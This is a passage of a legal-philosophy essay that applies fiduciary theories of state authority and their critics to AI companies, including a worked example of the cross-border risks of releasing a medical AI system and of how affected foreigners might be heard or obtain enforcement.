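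In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in an advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, welcomed this as support for his theory. It only partly supports the theory, which was mainly about what governments owe to foreigners, because the court was discussing what living people owe to later generations. The opinion is also not binding, as Gamboa, Munda and colleagues (2025) note, although it carries moral and persuasive authority.

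### From trustees to good neighbors

Criddle and Fox-Decent later based duties across borders on the equality of states instead, in *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law* (2026). The book's index has no entry for "fiduciary". If something one state does affects matters under another's authority, neither may judge its own case. Both must investigate, share information, consult and negotiate in good faith, and if that fails, turn to a mediator, an arbitrator or a court.

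One of their main examples is a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In the late 1920s it was releasing sulfur dioxide that drifted across the border and ruined orchards and farmland in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed by treaty that the smelter would pay for damage before 1932 and that arbitrators would decide the rest. In 1941 the arbitrators held that a state may not let anyone use its territory to cause serious damage by fumes in another state, if the evidence is clear. Canada was therefore responsible for controlling the company, even though it had not caused the pollution itself. In *Pollution*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) treat the decision as a foundation of modern environmental law.

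The change makes the theory less paternalistic because it treats foreigners as neighbors rather than wards. It also connects the theory more closely to treaties and decisions that governments already accept. But the right to a hearing now belongs mainly to the foreigner's government. The farmers in Washington could rely on their government to argue for them, but refugees often can't, because their government is trying to kill them.

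### Beneficiaries, purposes and motives

Seth Davis challenged the basis of the fiduciary theory in "The False Promise of Fiduciary Government" (2014). He argued that private fiduciaries usually have identifiable beneficiaries and a fairly clear purpose, which let a court judge their work, but that government has neither. A member of Congress might be a fiduciary for the people who voted for her, for everyone in her district or for the whole country. Citizens also want their government to pursue many conflicting goals, such as protecting freedom and raising incomes.

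In *The Private Law State*, Davis adds that nothing in the idea of a fiduciary requires states to serve humanity. Company directors are fiduciaries, and on the usual view they owe their duties only to shareholders. A state could likewise be loyal only to its own citizens. He thinks Criddle and Fox-Decent extend the duty to humanity only by adding a cosmopolitan premise, that states may not unilaterally adopt policies that harm foreigners' rights. Fiduciary duties in private law also developed alongside particular courts and remedies, and Davis sees no reason to expect the same duties to work without those courts and remedies.

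Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that they never expected the word "fiduciary" to settle anything by itself. They argue from two principles, that nobody should be at the mercy of another's will and that nobody should use people merely as means, which they find in both private fiduciary law and international law. This answers the charge that they copied private law carelessly. But in making this reply they concede much of what Davis wanted, because calling someone who rejects those principles a fiduciary doesn't give them a duty to humanity. OpenAI's use of the word doesn't establish such a duty by itself either.

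Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob raised a different problem in "Fiduciary Political Theory: A Critique" (2016). In their view, loyalty depends on how a fiduciary deliberates, so a loyal fiduciary must treat the beneficiary's interests as reasons for acting and keep looking for new information about those interests. International law usually requires less. A government that stops torturing prisoners only because torture produces bad intelligence complies fully with the ban but shows those prisoners no loyalty. The fiduciary model fits elected office poorly for the same reason, since democracy relies partly on politicians who do what voters want to keep their seats.

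Criddle and Fox-Decent answered that reasons do matter in human rights law, because a state that limits a right must justify the limit. They also cite Chimène Keitner's finding that governments publicly defended their use of force in Kosovo, Iraq, Crimea and Syria. These examples don't support their answer much, because Russia was among the governments that offered justifications, and a government's public reasons may have nothing to do with its real ones.

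Leib and Galoob seem right about much of international law, but their account of fiduciary duty fits those who control powerful AI fairly well. If a company takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, the disaster will almost certainly not happen, so a good outcome is very weak evidence that the decision was sound. Outsiders can learn more from what the company considered, whom it consulted and how it used the answers.

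Gowder (2018), in *Institutions and Instrumentalization in International Law*, admires the theory but doubts that anyone can apply the rule against using people merely as means. Suppose an army stops a genocide and foreseeably kills ten civilians. The firebombing of Dresden killed far more people for less reason, but both armies sacrificed some people for others. Fox-Decent suggested to him by email that the army stopping the genocide could plausibly claim to act even on behalf of the ten, while the bombers of Dresden could not. Gowder considers this distinction sound but stricter than the usual idea of proportionate harm. If a state could save a hundred people by shooting one innocent person, some would call the killing proportionate, but the state could not plausibly claim to act on that person's behalf.

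### "Who asked you?"

Frédéric Mégret, a law professor at McGill, thinks the theory neglects how a state comes to be anyone's fiduciary. In *Preface*, Mégret (2018) asks on behalf of unwilling beneficiaries, "Who asked you to have fiduciary duties towards me?" Many Catalans would want to leave Spain even if Madrid governed them well. As Gowder reads the theory, they would have no claim to leave a Spain that fulfilled its fiduciary duties unless they could build a state that would also fulfill them.

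Mégret also objects that the theory has too little room for democracy. Suppose British voters insist on leaving the European Union without a deal, and the prime minister is certain this will ruin them. A guardian would overrule them, while a democratic leader would probably obey. Criddle and Fox-Decent value democratic debate as a way for governments to justify themselves to the public, but a public that only hears justifications has less control than one that chooses its own aims.

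His most serious worry is that the theory gives governments power while appearing only to restrain them. Colonial rulers also claimed to be caring for people, as American officials did when they took control of Native Americans' land. Criddle and Fox-Decent blame colonialism itself rather than the idea of a trust. In their 2018 reply, they accept that behaving well may not be enough to make a state legitimate if it gained its power by conquest.

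Despite all this, Mégret thinks the theory is most useful for people outside a state's borders, because they can't vote there and have few other protections. He imagines Brazil holding the Amazon partly as custodian for humanity, so that its president could not dismiss the fires there as Brazil's own business. But he asks why Brazil should pay the whole cost of a forest that benefits everyone. A private trustee could avoid a conflict of interest by turning down a second set of beneficiaries, but Brazil can't stop governing Brazilians or move the Amazon. If a few countries had to restrain their AI companies for the world's sake, they could also object to bearing the whole cost.

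### Power without public authority

OpenAI might try to use the theory to support its charter. It could argue that it is a fiduciary for humanity because it has great power over strangers, and power is legitimate only if its holder uses it for the people subject to it.

That reasoning leaves out the first step of the argument, which is that private parties may not dictate terms to one another, even with good intentions. A company that decides what dangers everyone must live with is like the stronger neighbor, whose promise to set the boundary fairly wouldn't give him the right to set it. Criddle and Fox-Decent describe public authority as the remedy for this kind of power. They also say that a fiduciary relationship arises from "entrusted" power, and nobody entrusted OpenAI with its power. On this reading, the theory implies that the company's power is wrongful and that states must bring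 it under law.

The company may still owe duties in the meantime. Suppose Paul dies, and his brother Mark starts collecting the rent and signing leases without being appointed. Courts can treat Mark as a trustee because he has acted like one. He has to account for the rent and give up any profit, but he gains no right to stay on as trustee. Criddle and Fox-Decent take a similar view of a state that uses force against an armed group in another country. While it does so, it exercises public power in place of the local government, so it must respect the local people's right to life.

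This seems the best way to apply the theory to AI controllers. They can have duties because of the power they exercise, but those duties don't make the power legitimate. Like Mark, they should keep records, avoid profiting from decisions they had no right to make alone, and hand those decisions over to a proper authority once one is ready. A company that lobbied to prevent such an authority would breach that last duty, as Mark would if he changed the locks.

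Carmakers also put strangers at risk, but this does not make them tyrants, because legislatures decide how fast people may drive and what brakes a car must have. A carmaker that obeys the law has not imposed its own view of acceptable danger on everyone. OpenAI has a certificate of incorporation from Delaware and an agreement with California, but neither sets a maximum risk to the public.

Public authorization would require a legislature or regulator that the public can influence to set a limit on the risk, check that the company stayed within it and be able to withdraw its approval. A license that a company bought with campaign donations would violate the theory's rule against corruption. Even an honest regulator could authorize risks only for the people it represents.

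Putting governments in charge is also dangerous, because a government that can license a powerful model may be able to take it over and use it against its opponents. Under the theory, this would be as clearly wrong as a company doing the same, but the theory doesn't explain how to prevent it.

### One company decides alone

Suppose a company in California has built a medical AI system that it plans to sell for one year. It expects the system to save 500 lives, 200 of them in the United States. Its tests also suggest a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use the system to start an epidemic that kills 10 million people around the world, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so about 40 of those expected deaths would be in the United States.

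| | Lives saved | Expected deaths | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 200 | 40 | 160 saved |
| Rest of the world | 300 | 960 | 660 lost |
| World | 500 | 1,000 | 500 lost |

If the company decides alone, it imposes its decision on everyone, even if total gains exceed total losses. If an American regulator approves the release, Americans have at least had a say through their government, and on average they gain. Nobody has represented the other 96 percent of humanity. They lose on average, so it is hard to see how anyone could release the system on their behalf.

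Environmental law provides a model for hearing outsiders. The Espoo Convention, a United Nations treaty, requires a country to notify its neighbors of projects likely to cause them serious harm, assess that harm, consult them and take due account of the results. The country must then explain its decision in writing. The neighbors have no veto. The convention doesn't cover AI, but a duty to hear outsiders about this release could follow the same steps.

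The company and its government would have to give notice before the release. Notice matters most if people can download the system, because the company couldn't take it back. The notice would also need to include the evidence. In 1954 the United States told ships to avoid a 50,000-square-mile area around its hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as scientists had projected, the weather shifted, and radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the area. One of the crew died six months later. The United States had told other governments where it was safe to sail, but they couldn't have challenged that conclusion without seeing the calculations. If publishing the details would help criminals, independent experts from several countries could examine them in private.

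The company couldn't interview eight billion people. Governments could speak for most of them, but some would ignore their own people or trade their safety for a data center. So anyone should be able to send written objections, and someone independent of the company should group similar ones and present the most serious.

The company would then have to answer them. Suppose Kenya's health ministry objects that its people would wait months longer than Americans for a vaccine. The company would have to do more than say it takes safety seriously. It could block questions about dangerous viruses, pay for vaccine production in Africa or show that Kenya had misread the tests. If a safeguard would cost very little, Benvenisti's principle suggests that the American government should insist on it. If Kenya and the United States still disagreed, Criddle and Fox-Decent would send them to a mediator or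 arbitrator.

If this process keeps the system from patients for 90 days, about 120 people will die whom it would have saved. Assuming the company would otherwise have released the system unchanged, the hearing would have to cut the risk of an epidemic by about an eighth to make up for those deaths. One effective safeguard might achieve this, but if the company published every objection and changed nothing, the delay would cause deaths without reducing the risk.

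The company could hold such a hearing even if no law required it. That would be much better than silence, but the company would still decide whose objections counted and whether it had answered them.

### Who could enforce a duty to outsiders

Kenya would have trouble taking its complaint to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it for supporting rebels there, and China has no general acceptance in force. Even if Kenya won, the Security Council would have to enforce the judgment, and the United States and China can veto its decisions. The Trail smelter's neighbors succeeded because two friendly governments agreed to arbitrate, and they still waited until 1941 for the final ruling. They also had dead trees as evidence, whereas Kenya would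 be complaining about an epidemic that had not happened.

Committees that monitor human rights treaties can hear some complaints from individuals. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted that a state may be responsible for harm to children abroad from emissions it controls. But it rejected the complaint, which 16 children had brought against five countries, because the children had not tried those countries' courts first. The United States has never ratified the treaty that this committee monitors, and a committee's findings cannot be enforced the way a court's judgment can.

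American courts would probably do little to help Kenya before the release. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) explain in *Extraterritorial Lawmaking* that judges presume federal statutes don't reach people and activities abroad, and hesitate to apply those statutes where another country has the stronger interest. An injured Kenyan might later sue the company under ordinary accident law, but that wouldn't give her a hearing before the release.

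Mégret suggests that citizens could instead use their own constitutions to restrain what their government does to foreigners. His example is a Montreal professor who sued to stop Canada from exporting combat vehicles to Saudi Arabia, where the government might have used them against protesters. The Canadian courts rejected the suit. Still, Californians who objected to the epidemic risk would have votes and access to the courts, which Kenyans lack.

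Other governments can sometimes act directly. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 and €4.3 billion in 2018 under European competition law, although Google is based in California. The Commission had leverage because Google wanted European customers. Kenya is a much smaller market, and banning the medical system would not keep an epidemic out. Criddle and Fox-Decent would also object if Europe alone set rules for the whole world, since that would replace a company's unilateral decision with a foreign government's. They want the governments concerned to consult and agree on rules. According to *What the ICJ's historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (Winzer and Adolph, 2025), states' duty to prevent climate harm already includes regulating private actors. A similar duty for AI would give Kenya a legal reason to demand that the United States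 regulate the company, but no way to force the United States to do so.

Locke thought that people could rebel, or "appeal to heaven," when they had no judge on earth to appeal to. The threat of rebellion has restrained many governments, but Kenyans can't overthrow a company in California or the government that licenses it. If no government acts, they depend on the company's employees, its customers and American voters to object for them.

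Gowder draws a more practical duty from the theory. A lawyer must keep clients' money in a separate account, because otherwise she could easily mix it with her own. In the same way, he argues, states and international bodies must build the institutions they need to do their duty. A government with no one able to examine a powerful AI model can't give due regard to the people the model endangers, at home or abroad, so it would first have to hire and train inspectors. Gowder accepts that his argument might require far more international law and organization than exists now, and he would welcome that.
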